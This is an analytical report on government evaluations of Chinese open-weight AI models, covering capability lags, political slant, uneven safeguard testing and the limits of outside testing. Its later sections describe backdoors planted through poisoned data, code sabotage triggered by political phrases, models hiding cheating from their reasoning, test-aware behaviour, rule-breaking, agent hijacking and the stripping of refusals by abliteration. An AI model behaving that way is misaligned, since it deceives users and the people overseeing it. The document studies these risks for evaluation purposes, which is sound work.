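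Open models seem to lag much further behind on held-out tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the team behind WeirdML, a private benchmark of machine-learning tasks, covers eight private benchmarks and nine public ones. The team set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every 5 percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model passing a threshold and the first open model passing it. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 passed them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. By spring 2026 the lag was four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten on the private ones. Epoch's figure for May falls within the range for public benchmarks, and CAISI's falls within the range for private ones.

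The WeirdML team suspected that developers of open models had trained on public test questions or tuned their models to do well on those tests. They also said private tests might exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which can degrade them slightly. Closed models may also have had an advantage on some private tests, since OpenAI had access to some of the questions in one of them, FrontierMath. CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running V4 Pro itself.

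Evaluators also disagree about whether the gap is growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasted CAISI's chart, which showed American models pulling away, with the private firm Artificial Analysis's index, which showed the gap staying about the same. The date at which the trend lines start may explain part of the disagreement. The WeirdML team found that the gap was smallest around R1's release in January 2025 and had grown since. In its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI fitted its trend lines only to models from OpenAI's o1 onwards, so the Chinese line begins at about the time the gap was smallest.

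The following table compares estimates of how far behind the same models are. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses Artificial Analysis' index and measures the lag from the first closed model that scored at least as high. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses Epoch's separate index for hacking.

| Model | Evaluator | Tests | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
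| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Its own selection | About 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five domains | About 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Four domains | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | About 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Simulated networks | Almost 7 |
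| GLM-5.3 | CAISI | Hacking | About 4 |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Hacking | 6–7 |

The two governments both estimate that GLM-5.2 is about four months behind in hacking. CAISI's and Epoch's estimates for GLM-5.3 differ by two or three months, but UK AISI found a difference of that size between two kinds of hacking test on a single model. An estimated lag therefore means little unless the reader knows which tests it is based on.

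Rankings based on users' preferences can differ even more from government tests. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at designing web pages and other user interfaces on Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI found Kimi K3 well behind the best American models at hacking. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability had an unusually wide margin of error because it was based only on ExploitBench's 41 tasks.

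The gap on Artificial Analysis' index, previously steady, had widened by November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported scores of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Some of the increase came from Artificial Analysis recently changing its method and adding tests on which Chinese models did slightly worse.

### What the lag is useful for

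A lag gives a rough idea of how soon a danger seen in leading models will appear in one that anyone can download. UK AISI describes it as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses. A four-month lag gives them half as much time as an eight-month lag.

But these estimates give the age of the closed models that open ones have now caught up with, while defenders need to know when open models will catch up with today's best. The WeirdML team pointed out that nobody can measure this until open models have caught up. UK AISI likewise warned that its July figures did not predict when an open model would match the large advances seen in April with GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic's tests showed GLM-5.3 close to Mythos Preview about five months later.

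The size of the lead also matters to people who want AI development to slow down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, but none of them had a clear answer.

How far a model lags in ability also doesn't show how strong its safeguards are. UK AISI found that refusals barely hindered its tests of open models. V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, usually one that involved reverse engineering a program, but complied after the testers repeated the request a few times. It was also cheaper to use than Opus 4.5, which matched it in ability, at 28 cents per task versus $12.50 on tasks that both models solved every time.

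## How did national-security framing shape what was measured and reported?

Capability lags, party narratives and download counts mainly interest a government watching a rival, and would be of little use to a developer checking whether its own model was safe. The national-security aims clearly influenced which questions CAISI asked and how officials announced the results, although their effect on the measurements themselves is harder to establish. CAISI had a good reason for each choice it made in setting up the models, but together those choices favoured the American ones.

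### Which questions CAISI asked

NIST's six announced findings on DeepSeek closely follow the list of subjects that the AI Action Plan gave CAISI. Performance and adoption are on the list by name, cost bears on competition, hijacking and jailbreaking are vulnerabilities, and Chinese Communist Party narratives are a form of foreign influence. The list does not cover whether a model deceives its user or cheats at a task, and NIST announced no results on either.

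The mandate can't be the whole explanation, because the Commerce Department had also asked for a search for backdoors and NIST reported no such search. Downloads are easy to count, but nobody had a reliable way to find backdoors. CAISI probably chose its measures based on what it could measure as well as what officials wanted to know.

A national-security agency could have good reason to test for deception. Pistillo and Stix (2025), in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, argued that a model can threaten national security if it schemes, meaning that it pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. They recommended that the Department of War, the intelligence agencies, NIST and CAISI use their existing testing programmes to look for scheming. Their memorandum was about AI that defence and intelligence agencies would use themselves. In its work on Chinese models, CAISI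 looked for danger from a foreign state or from an attacker misusing the model, not from the model's own conduct.

The political questions were one-sided too. CAISI checked American and Chinese models for Chinese party talking points, but it reported no check of either for American government ones. The 2–3% rate for the American models therefore measures only how often they repeated Chinese party claims. A matching test would ask the same models about subjects on which the American government's account conflicts with independent evidence. If each country's models favoured their own government about equally, DeepSeek's slant would look like a general tendency of language models.

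An American agency can reply that its job is to protect Americans from foreign influence. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that the most significant risks of Chinese AI come from China's political system, because the Chinese Communist Party treats AI as a tool of statecraft (CNAS, 2026).

Politics and security may also be connected more directly. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article by a former official who led the State Department's AI diplomacy, cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike. DeepSeek's R1 became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt touched on subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. This suggests that a model's political training could damage its work on nonpolitical tasks. None of the findings NIST announced covers this effect.

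### Checking the party-narrative finding

In October 2026 Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, published Anthony Ozerov's *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, which studied the same subject by a different method. Ozerov reported asking Chinese, American and other models hundreds of questions about China in five languages. Some questions were factual and others asked for opinions or value judgements. He scored the answers from −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most).

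Ozerov counted an answer as pro-China if it agreed with official positions, described the Chinese government positively by Western liberal-democratic standards, or sided with government authority on a question of values. CAISI had counted agreement with particular inaccurate or misleading claims. A model could score high with Ozerov by praising strong government without saying anything false, so his scores can't confirm NIST's "four times" figure.

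They do support the general finding. Ozerov's main chart, which seems to rank 25 models from most to least pro-China, begins with DeepSeek's R1 and five other Chinese models. After those six, models from different countries are mixed together. A South Korean model, Solar Pro 4, ranks above four Chinese ones, and three American models rank above Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro.

The OpenAI and Anthropic models are all among the last eight in Ozerov's ranking. Those two companies made all four of CAISI's reference models in 2025, so CAISI may have chosen the American developers whose models contrast most with DeepSeek's. But Ozerov tested newer models, and the ranking may have been different a year earlier.

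Ozerov also confirmed that language matters. Most models, American ones included, were more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, and the difference was much larger for Chinese models. When he forced the models to answer yes or no, some results changed substantially, and the models reasoned more often about which answer the tester expected. Telling a model that it was working for a US company generally reduced its pro-China lean, as did running Chinese models inside coding-agent software. An American business that uses a Chinese model as an agent may therefore see less slant than a question-and-answer test would suggest.

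DeepSeek's latest model often refused political questions, while other recent Chinese models rarely refused and often endorsed Beijing's position. Ozerov's chart lets readers count refusals as neutral or pro-China, or leave them out. CAISI's score counts only agreement, so readers can't choose how to treat refusals.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) looked at where the slant comes from by comparing the internal workings of different models, without specifying in advance what differences to look for. In a DeepSeek-R1 model and a Qwen3 model, it found a feature (a recurring pattern of internal activity) connected with alignment to the Chinese government. To measure the feature's effect on answers, the researchers strengthened and weakened it while the models answered 30 neutrally worded questions on subjects such as Tiananmen Square. Because the search had no political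 starting point, the slant is unlikely to be a product of CAISI's choice of questions.

*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared R1's answers to 100 questions on China-sensitive subjects with those of a group of mostly Western models. R1's answers consistently differed, but those from a copy hosted by Amazon Web Services did not, possibly because Amazon had added its own instructions or filters. The paper also cautions that a comparison with Asian models might have given a different result.

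### Unequal safeguards

In its report on GLM-5.2, CAISI explained which models had system-level safeguards. This was the arrangement:

| | Safeguards on | Safeguards off |
|---|---|---|
| American closed models | Hijacking and refusal tests | Capability tests |
| Chinese open-weight models | – | All tests |

CAISI could justify each choice. It switched off the American models' safeguards for the capability tests to measure the most those models could do. It left the safeguards on for the hijacking and refusal tests because the public gets the models with safeguards on. The Chinese models had no added safeguards because a downloaded copy comes with none.

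Testing the American models without filters on hacking tasks and with filters on biology questions favored them in both comparisons. The public gets the filtered version of GPT-5.5, which might refuse some of the hacking tasks that the unfiltered version solved. CAISI disclosed this in an appendix, but in its summary it reported that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models without mentioning that the American models had filters.

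This is the right comparison for a company choosing between a Claude subscription and an unprotected copy of GLM-5.2 on its own servers. It doesn't show which developer did better at training a model to refuse, or how GLM-5.2 would perform if a careful host added filters.

CAISI already had versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the filters off, so it could have run the refusal tests on them to measure how much of the gap came from the filters rather than from training. It could also have put GLM-5.2 behind an open-weight filter, such as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, to find out what a careful host could achieve.

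CAISI included no American open-weight model in these tests, though one would have been another useful control. It concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably harder to hijack than "other open weight models", but the only others it had tested for hijacking were Chinese.

It's unclear whether the 2025 comparison had the same problem. CAISI must have reached GPT-5 and Opus 4 through a hosted service, but NIST's announcement doesn't specify whether filters were on. They may have been off, since American developers have often given CAISI versions with reduced safeguards. If they were on, they may account for part of the jailbreaking gap.

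### How officials presented the results

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the most quoted remarks about the DeepSeek evaluation. In NIST's announcement he called it "a groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI" and said it was clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". In a social media post that Tom's Hardware quoted, he added that "allowing our adversaries to control AI poses serious risks to our security".

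NIST's own text in the same announcement was milder. It called DeepSeek "a leading developer" and said the models' shortcomings "may pose a risk" to developers, consumers and national security. CAISI had disclaimed any general ranking of the models in its evaluation. Its staff had described how seven models did on particular tests, but Lutnick presented the results as a verdict on the United States and China. MeriTalk then attributed the words "American AI dominates" to the CAISI report in its headline.

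NIST's announcement also heightened the effect. Its title included "Shortcomings and Risks", and it gave most of the findings as ratios without the underlying rates. In a later article about hijacking, NIST described the same results more calmly, saying that DeepSeek's models "remain more vulnerable than leading U.S. models".

CAISI also found a serious weakness in an American product, one of OpenAI's agents. OpenAI presented the discovery as a success for its partnership with CAISI, whereas Lutnick presented the DeepSeek results as a reason to avoid foreign AI. OpenAI has described how CAISI's testers combined ordinary software flaws with agent hijacking to get past the agent's protections. The attack worked about half the time, but that rate isn't comparable with the 37% for R1 because CAISI built this attack for one finished product.

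### Eric Hartford's critique

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Eric Hartford called the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". Hartford makes Dolphin, a family of models he describes as uncensored, and believes users should decide what a model will do, so he would naturally think less of a test that rewards refusals. His claims vary in quality.

Hartford is right that NIST presented no evidence of backdoors, spyware or data theft, but NIST also reported no search for backdoors, so the lack of evidence is weak reassurance. Hartford invites readers to run the weights on their own machines with a network monitor and watch "exactly zero packets" leave. This experiment would show that the model doesn't contact anyone by itself, but it wouldn't reveal a backdoor that made the model write faulty code. It also wouldn't cover an agent with access to email, which can send out a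 password when an attacker tells it to, as an agent using DeepSeek's model did in CAISI's simulation.

Hartford also accuses NIST of deliberately confusing DeepSeek's app, which sends prompts to China, with the downloaded weights, which don't. The best-known accusation about data came from the House Select Committee on the CCP, which tied it to DeepSeek's "backend infrastructure". None of NIST's six findings concerns data transfer, and its results on hijacking, jailbreaking and CCP narratives do apply to downloaded weights. Hartford is right that the announcement never told readers that self-hosting avoids the privacy problem.

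His complaint about secret tests is partly correct. NIST acknowledged that CAISI had built some of the benchmarks privately, and outsiders can't repeat those. The secrecy keeps developers from training on the questions. Other benchmarks, including Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, are public, so anyone with enough computing power can check DeepSeek's scores on them. Secrecy matters more when the result depends on the tester's judgement, such as which hijacking attacks to use. CAISI's hijacking test was still private in 2026.

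CAISI's evaluation compared DeepSeek with another open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, so Hartford is wrong that it included none. He calls gpt-oss "hilariously easy to jailbreak" but apparently didn't notice that it was in the evaluation. He is right that the evaluation left out Meta's Llama and the French company Mistral's models. NIST's announcement gave no separate security results for gpt-oss, so it doesn't rule out his suggestion that open models in general have weaker protection.

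Hartford wrongly describes the cost finding as a comparison of price per token with no method behind it. CAISI compared total costs and, according to Daily Security Review, explained its choice of models. Hartford also says that DeepSeek's models did only "slightly worse" on certain benchmarks, which is hard to reconcile with 40% against 74% on Cybench.

He also objects that CAISI left out older American models, such as GPT-3 from 2020. A buyer in 2025 had no reason to consider GPT-3, but a comparison with older models would have shown whether DeepSeek's safeguards were one year behind or five. CAISI has since published lags for capability but not for safeguards.

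Hartford says the government wanted to protect American companies. Lutnick was largely open about this, promising that CAISI would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" (quoted in Mitchell (2026), *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). NIST describes CAISI as the AI industry's main point of contact in the government. The same small office therefore helps American developers and evaluates their foreign rivals, which is a conflict of interest even if it never altered a score. Hartford goes too far in calling this an attack on open source, since the White House had praised open-weight models two months earlier and wanted America to make more of them.

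### Other critics and defenders

Florian Brand and Nathan Lambert write Interconnects, a newsletter on open models. In *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (2026), they criticised how CAISI had measured DeepSeek V4 Pro but did not accuse CAISI of political bias. They objected to the weight of three tests in the overall gap and thought the agent set-up was too simple. CAISI gives each model basic tools and a fixed budget of tokens, whereas developers train their models to work inside fuller products, such as Claude Code or OpenCode, which help a model manage a long job.

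Brand and Lambert wanted testers to run each model in the software preferred for it, with prompts written for that model. They gave the example of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript. Its code has been moved from one programming language to another, with a million lines changed, although results from simple set-ups suggest that models can't yet do such work.

This would probably raise American and Chinese scores alike, but Brand and Lambert disagree about how it would affect the gap. Brand thinks open models are closer to closed ones in real use, while Lambert thinks the closed models are further ahead. Their criticism casts doubt on the size of the gap CAISI reported, but it is not evidence that CAISI skewed the result on purpose.

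Divyansh Kaushik of the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies defended the DeepSeek evaluation, telling Axios that it "confirms what people have long warned" and comparing the models to "Huawei on steroids". The former official writing in Just Security argued that Chinese developers publish little about safety, and that the international AI policy community has scrutinised American models while giving China "a free pass". UK AISI's many publications had covered only American systems until 2026, so on this view CAISI was correcting an imbalance.

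The official also said that CAISI's staff tested R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, when the office was still the AI Safety Institute. By this account, the results went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do with them. If that is accurate, political appointees controlled when the public learned of the results, which is different from changing them.

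However, Just Security's article overstates one finding when it says CAISI has found alignment with the party "deepening with every new Chinese model" across languages. In CAISI's report on Kimi K2 Thinking, the model scored about the same in Chinese as the older R1-0528, and CAISI called it "relatively uncensored" in English, Spanish and Arabic. CAISI's later reports don't include results on this, and Ozerov's chart ranks R1 as more pro-China than every newer Chinese model he tested.

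### Why the reports changed

CAISI has since published several results unfavorable to American developers, including DeepSeek V4 Pro's cost advantage and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. In its review of cheating on Cybench, NIST named OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 but no Chinese model.

The presentation also became plainer. NIST's pages on Kimi K2 Thinking and V4 Pro have neutral titles and no statement from Lutnick. But the charts still presented a national contest, with one line for American models and another for Chinese ones, and so did Lutnick's comments. When UK AISI and CAISI reported on Kimi K3 in July 2026, he posted that the model remained behind America's best. TechInformed led its story with the fact that the model had completed an attack on a simulated company network. Both accounts were accurate, but a security manager would learn more from TechInformed's.

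The tone had already changed by December 2025, when CAISI published its Kimi K2 Thinking report. CAISI's new director, the executive order of June 2026 and the joint report with Britain all came later, so they cannot explain the change. The DeepSeek evaluation came out ten weeks after the AI Action Plan and gave the administration an early achievement to announce. Later evaluations may have been routine, though this is only inference.

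From May 2026 the reports no longer covered party narratives or adoption. CAISI's official tasks had hardly changed, so its mandate is an unlikely cause, but its leadership had changed. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director after four days, partly because the administration disliked Anthropic, Transformer reported. Chris Fall had replaced him by early May. CAISI tested V4 Pro in April, and a small office without a settled director might have limited itself to essentials, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

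The June executive order put more emphasis on hacking by directing the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring advanced models' cyber capabilities. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the *Wall Street Journal* reported a week later, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they implemented the order.

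In a letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). One reason he gave was that its public reports on Chinese models help businesses avoid unsafe products. NIST published the GLM-5.2 assessment three weeks later, so either the pause had ended or it did not apply to foreign models. The order may have encouraged the focus on hacking in later reports, but it can't explain why the V4 Pro report was narrow, because that report came out a month before the order.

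The British partnership explains even less. It may have influenced the scope of the Kimi K3 report, but the two agencies said the model's hosting arrangements limited them to cyber tests. CAISI then evaluated GLM-5.3 without Britain and again tested only cyber capabilities.

The models' growing hacking ability best explains why the July and September reports concentrated on hacking. Japan's AI Safety Institute, which had different instructions and doesn't answer to Washington, also concentrated on hacking when it tested GLM-5.3, so the model's abilities are a more likely reason than American politics. But that ability doesn't explain why neither government reported on misaligned behaviour, since private testers at Irregular found signs of it in the same model.

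## Which parts of a developer's testing can a government do from published weights?

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets much of the access that testers of closed models have to negotiate. The European Union's Code of Practice asks developers who sign it to give independent evaluators access to the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards, among other things, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). With published weights, a tester can record the internal activity, read the reasoning and remove the model's refusals without asking anyone. But the download doesn't include the training data or the unfinished versions of the model, and the tester has no say in what the developer does next.

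A government can therefore do some of the six functions of in-house testing fully, some partly and some not at all:

| Function | Possible from published weights? | Published government results |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring dangerous capabilities | Yes for the finished model, no during training | Several, mostly on hacking |
| Testing the worst case | Yes | None in CAISI's work on DeepSeek or GLM-5.2 |
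| Testing for misaligned behaviour | Partly | None in CAISI's work on DeepSeek or GLM-5.2 |
| Repairing what the tests find | A government can test safeguards but can't change the developer's model | Refusal tests on hacking and biology |
| Deciding whether to release | No | – |
| Monitoring and disclosing afterwards | A government can publish results but can't see private use | The reports themselves, and some download counts |

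### Capabilities

Outside testers can measure a finished model's capabilities well. Three of them tested GLM-5.2's hacking skills and largely agreed. CAISI judged the model similar to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and UK AISI reached the same conclusion from its short tasks. The security company Irregular placed it in a similar range to Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but found it less reliable (*Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*). When Irregular gave GLM-5.2 open-ended research goals, the model inspected source code, built its own tools and followed up odd behaviour in its targets, but never reached a goal.

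A government tester can also run every model under the same rules. In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI gave all models the same simple agent program and limited them by "weighted tokens". Each token a model writes counts as 1, each new token it reads counts as 0.23, and every token it processes, including text it rereads, adds 0.02. For example, an agent might write 100,000 tokens, read 200,000 new ones, and process 5 million in all because it rereads earlier text at each step. It would then use 246,000 weighted tokens (100,000 + 46,000 + 100,000), about half of what CAISI allowed for a task on SWE-bench Verified.

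Equal budgets allow a fair comparison, which is enough for a buyer choosing between two models, but they don't show the most that a model can do. Someone deciding whether a model is dangerous needs to know how well it performs with the best tools and instructions an attacker could find. The only way to find out is to keep improving the tools and instructions until the score stops rising. Developers have an advantage in doing this because they know how they trained the model to work.

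One advantage governments have over developers is independence. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) complained that the outside reviewers AI companies use are not truly independent. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from a public site, so Z.ai could not choose the testers, limit their questions or delay their report.

The government's other advantage is access to classified information. A company can't easily judge whether a model's advice on nuclear weapons is correct, because most of its staff aren't allowed to see the information needed to check it. In 2025 Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, to build a classifier that distinguishes worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones. CAISI has instructions to work with the same parts of government, but it has published little that depends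 on classified information. Its biology test of GLM-5.2 graded how fully the model answered, not whether the answers were correct.

### Safeguards

A government can test how readily a model refuses harmful requests, but the result is most useful for predicting misuse by people who can't modify the model. If a company builds a public chatbot on GLM-5.2, its customers can only type prompts, so CAISI's refusal rates show roughly how often the model would refuse a malicious customer. The rates are of little use for a criminal who hosts the model and removes its refusals, which is why CAISI called its results a lower bound. The risk from that criminal depends on how capable the model is once it complies.

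Because CAISI ran the weights, it also did not test any safeguards on Z.ai's service, which many people use to access GLM-5.2. Testing that service requires only an account, but the company can then see the test questions.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, tested GLM-5.2 through the API. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, SaferAI found that the model refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given ("dual-use" work has both legitimate and harmful purposes), but CAISI found that it refused most malicious hacking requests.

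| | SaferAI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Z.ai's API | Weights on CAISI's own servers |
| Hacking requests with a stated criminal purpose | – | 30 requests, most refused |
| Hacking tasks without one | None refused | 10 tasks, none refused |
| Biology | Dual-use tasks, none refused | Sensitive questions, answered more often than by American models but less often than by other Chinese ones |

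For hacking, the difference comes from the tasks. GLM-5.2 mostly refused when CAISI's requests stated a criminal purpose, but it refused none of CAISI's ten tasks without one, which matches SaferAI's result. A model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still have about a 6% chance of refusing none of ten, but SaferAI's result makes luck an unlikely explanation.

The method of access probably explains little. A company can add filters to its API, so a tester who uses the API should see more refusals than one who runs the weights directly. SaferAI used the API and saw none, so any filters Z.ai had did not stop these tasks. The two testers may also have run nearly the same model. The weights come in full-precision and compressed versions, and CAISI chose the compressed one because Z.ai seemed to be serving it to customers.

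The biology results are harder to reconcile. GLM-5.2 answered fewer of CAISI's questions than the other Chinese models, so it must have declined some. CAISI picked its questions for their sensitivity, and SaferAI's tasks may have looked more like ordinary laboratory work. CAISI keeps its questions private, so outsiders can't compare the two sets. CAISI could easily resolve this by testing both the API and the published weights with its questions, if it was willing to let Z.ai see them.

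SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web. CAISI measured the model's general scientific knowledge and its willingness to answer dangerous biology questions, but not its skill at dangerous biology. SaferAI, a nonprofit with an API account, therefore got closer to this part of a developer's testing than CAISI did with the weights.

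### Worst-case testing

Worst-case testing suits outside testers of open-weight models because they can do everything an attacker can. The least demanding step is abliteration, which Anthropic used on GLM-5.3 and which requires no new training data. The next step is to train the model further on dangerous tasks, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

OpenAI retrained only its own model, so its study could not show which open-weight model would be most dangerous if attackers used it. A government, with no model of its own to favour, could improve on this by retraining every leading open-weight model with the same method and data, then measuring how much each release adds to the capabilities attackers already have.

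CAISI has not reported taking either step for DeepSeek's models or GLM-5.2. The omission probably had little effect on its hacking scores for GLM-5.2, since the model refused none of the ten exploit tasks. But Anthropic's experience suggests that expert effort can reveal more than a standard benchmark. Kumari reported that Anthropic's researchers, working with GLM-5.3, found exploitable flaws in wireless and graphics drivers and in the software of network-connected devices.

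Refusals could hide much more of a model's ability in biology, as they did with gpt-oss until OpenAI retrained it. A government that tested only the published version would have learned almost nothing about the model's ability to help create biological threats.

Money is one likely reason for the gap, since matching the computing budget of OpenAI's simulated attacker could take a large share of CAISI's $10 million a year. Abliteration costs far less, so money can't explain why CAISI skipped that too. Another possibility is that CAISI did such work in secret. A report on how to make a model better at biological weapons would help people who want to build them, so officials could reasonably keep it classified. They could still publish a short verdict, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

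### Misaligned behaviour

Testers can look for some kinds of misaligned behaviour without the developer's help. Irregular tested the released version of GLM-5.3 and found that it reproduced memorised code after the testers had forbidden it. The testers set a rule, gave the model a reason to break it, and checked the transcripts as well as the answers. Help Net Security reported that Irregular had also seen closed models draw on memorised code, but in tests where no rule forbade it.

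CAISI could do the same in the simulated office from its hijacking tests. It could check whether an agent hides a mistake from its user, reads files it has no permission to open, or claims to have done work it never did.

The results are hard to interpret without knowing how the developer trained the model. Irregular's advice to monitor a model's reasoning works only if that reasoning accurately reflects what the model is doing. In March 2025 OpenAI researchers described an experiment in which they penalised a model during training for writing down plans to cheat. The model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. A developer knows whether it has trained its model's reasoning in this way. A government that has only the weights couldn't tell whether reasoning with no plans to cheat came from a model that behaved well or from one that had learned to leave them out.

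### Why a clean test can't rule out hidden behaviour

Tests show only how a model responds to the prompts they include, so they can miss a backdoor, which is designed to stay inactive on those prompts. The weights contain the backdoor, but they are billions of numbers, and nobody can find it just by reading them.

Planting a backdoor may take only a small amount of poisoned training data. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science, reported that adding about 250 poisoned documents to a model's training data was enough to make it produce gibberish whenever its input contained a particular phrase. Roughly the same number worked for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger model had trained on more than 20 times as much data.

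Those models were much smaller than DeepSeek's, and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour. The researchers didn't know whether an equally small number of documents could teach a large model something subtler, such as leaving a security flaw in a company's software. If so, an outsider might plant a backdoor by putting pages on the web for developers to collect, and the developer might not know. The developer could at least search the training data, which a government with only the weights couldn't do.

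Ordinary testing does little to rule out rare faults. If a tester tries n prompts and never sees a behaviour, the tester can be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than about 3/n of such prompts. After 30,000 prompts without the behaviour, that limit is 1 in 10,000. A fault at that rate would have appeared nearly 10,000 times in the 97.5 million queries that OpenRouter passed to DeepSeek V3.1 in four weeks.

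Even this limit holds only if the test prompts resemble real ones. Someone who plants a trigger will choose a phrase that nobody else would type. A list of 10,000 common words gives a trillion possible three-word phrases, too many for a tester to try.

### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek's code

Testers can sometimes guess a trigger, particularly if it comes from a developer's known political constraints. CrowdStrike guessed one for DeepSeek-R1. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes how the company's researchers gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied one line of the instructions. The researchers used that line to specify whom the code was for, such as a financial institution or a group "run by Uyghurs". This had no bearing on the task, so it should not have affected the quality of the code.

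The researchers tried 121 versions of the line and repeated each prompt five times, for 30,250 prompts per model. Another language model graded the code for security flaws. A human annotator graded 85 of the answers to check the grading model, which identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

Without any such line, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. When the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate of severe flaws rose to 27.2%. That is an increase of 8 percentage points, or 43% of the starting rate, which CrowdStrike described as almost 50%.

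That result is weak evidence on its own. Each version of the line produced 250 answers, so the two rates correspond to 68 flawed answers and about 48. If the answers are independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large in about 3% of comparisons. With 120 versions to compare against the baseline, CrowdStrike could expect three or four such gaps even if the line made no difference. The pattern across versions is more convincing, because the lines that mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, all led to significantly less secure code.

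The researchers then asked R1 to build a complete web application for a Uyghur community group. The app worked but did not check who was logging in, so anyone could open the administrator's page. The researchers repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. The same kind of website for a football fan club also had flaws, but they were much milder.

R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases. It often wrote a full plan for the work in its reasoning, then refused in one line. CrowdStrike ran the weights itself, so the refusals must have come from training.

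CrowdStrike thought DeepSeek probably had not deliberately trained R1 to write bad code. It suggested that training the model to follow the party's values had taught it to associate these groups with bad things, and that the association spread to the code it wrote. Researchers call this kind of spread emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike could not confirm the explanation without knowing how DeepSeek trained the model.

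CrowdStrike sells protection against insecure software, so it gains when companies worry about AI-written code, and its article ends with an invitation to try its product. But it published its list of trigger phrases, with some company names removed, and described its method in enough detail for others to attempt a similar test. It also cautioned that models from other countries might have their own triggers. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) discusses the finding alongside xAI's Grok.

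CAISI could have found this effect, since it had the same weights and tested the model's coding ability. But the flaw appeared only when CrowdStrike combined programming with political subjects, and CAISI tested the two separately, measuring whether code worked and what the model said about China.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it can tell it is being tested. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked several leading models to distinguish transcripts of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. Humans would do so about 92% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, which an international panel of experts wrote for governments, warned that models had become more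 likely to tell tests from real use.

A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. But if it behaves better when it detects signs of a test, a government's results will be too favourable, and more tests of the same kind won't correct them. Simulated offices and networks may be easy to recognise, especially if the training data included descriptions of them.

Testers with the weights have an advantage over those with only an API account, because they can examine and alter a model's internal activity. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, its researchers identified patterns in the model's internal activity associated with recognising a test, and suppressed them. In some tests the model then misbehaved more often. A government could try the same experiment on any open-weight model, but it would need specialised staff, and suppressing the patterns may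 also disturb the model's other behaviour.

Another experiment at Anthropic, in March 2025, gives some idea of how much each kind of access helps. The company trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what it was. The three teams with the weights and the training data succeeded, and the fourth, which had only API access, failed. A government testing DeepSeek has the weights but not the data, and none of the four teams had that combination. The successful teams also knew that there was something to find, which a government may not know.

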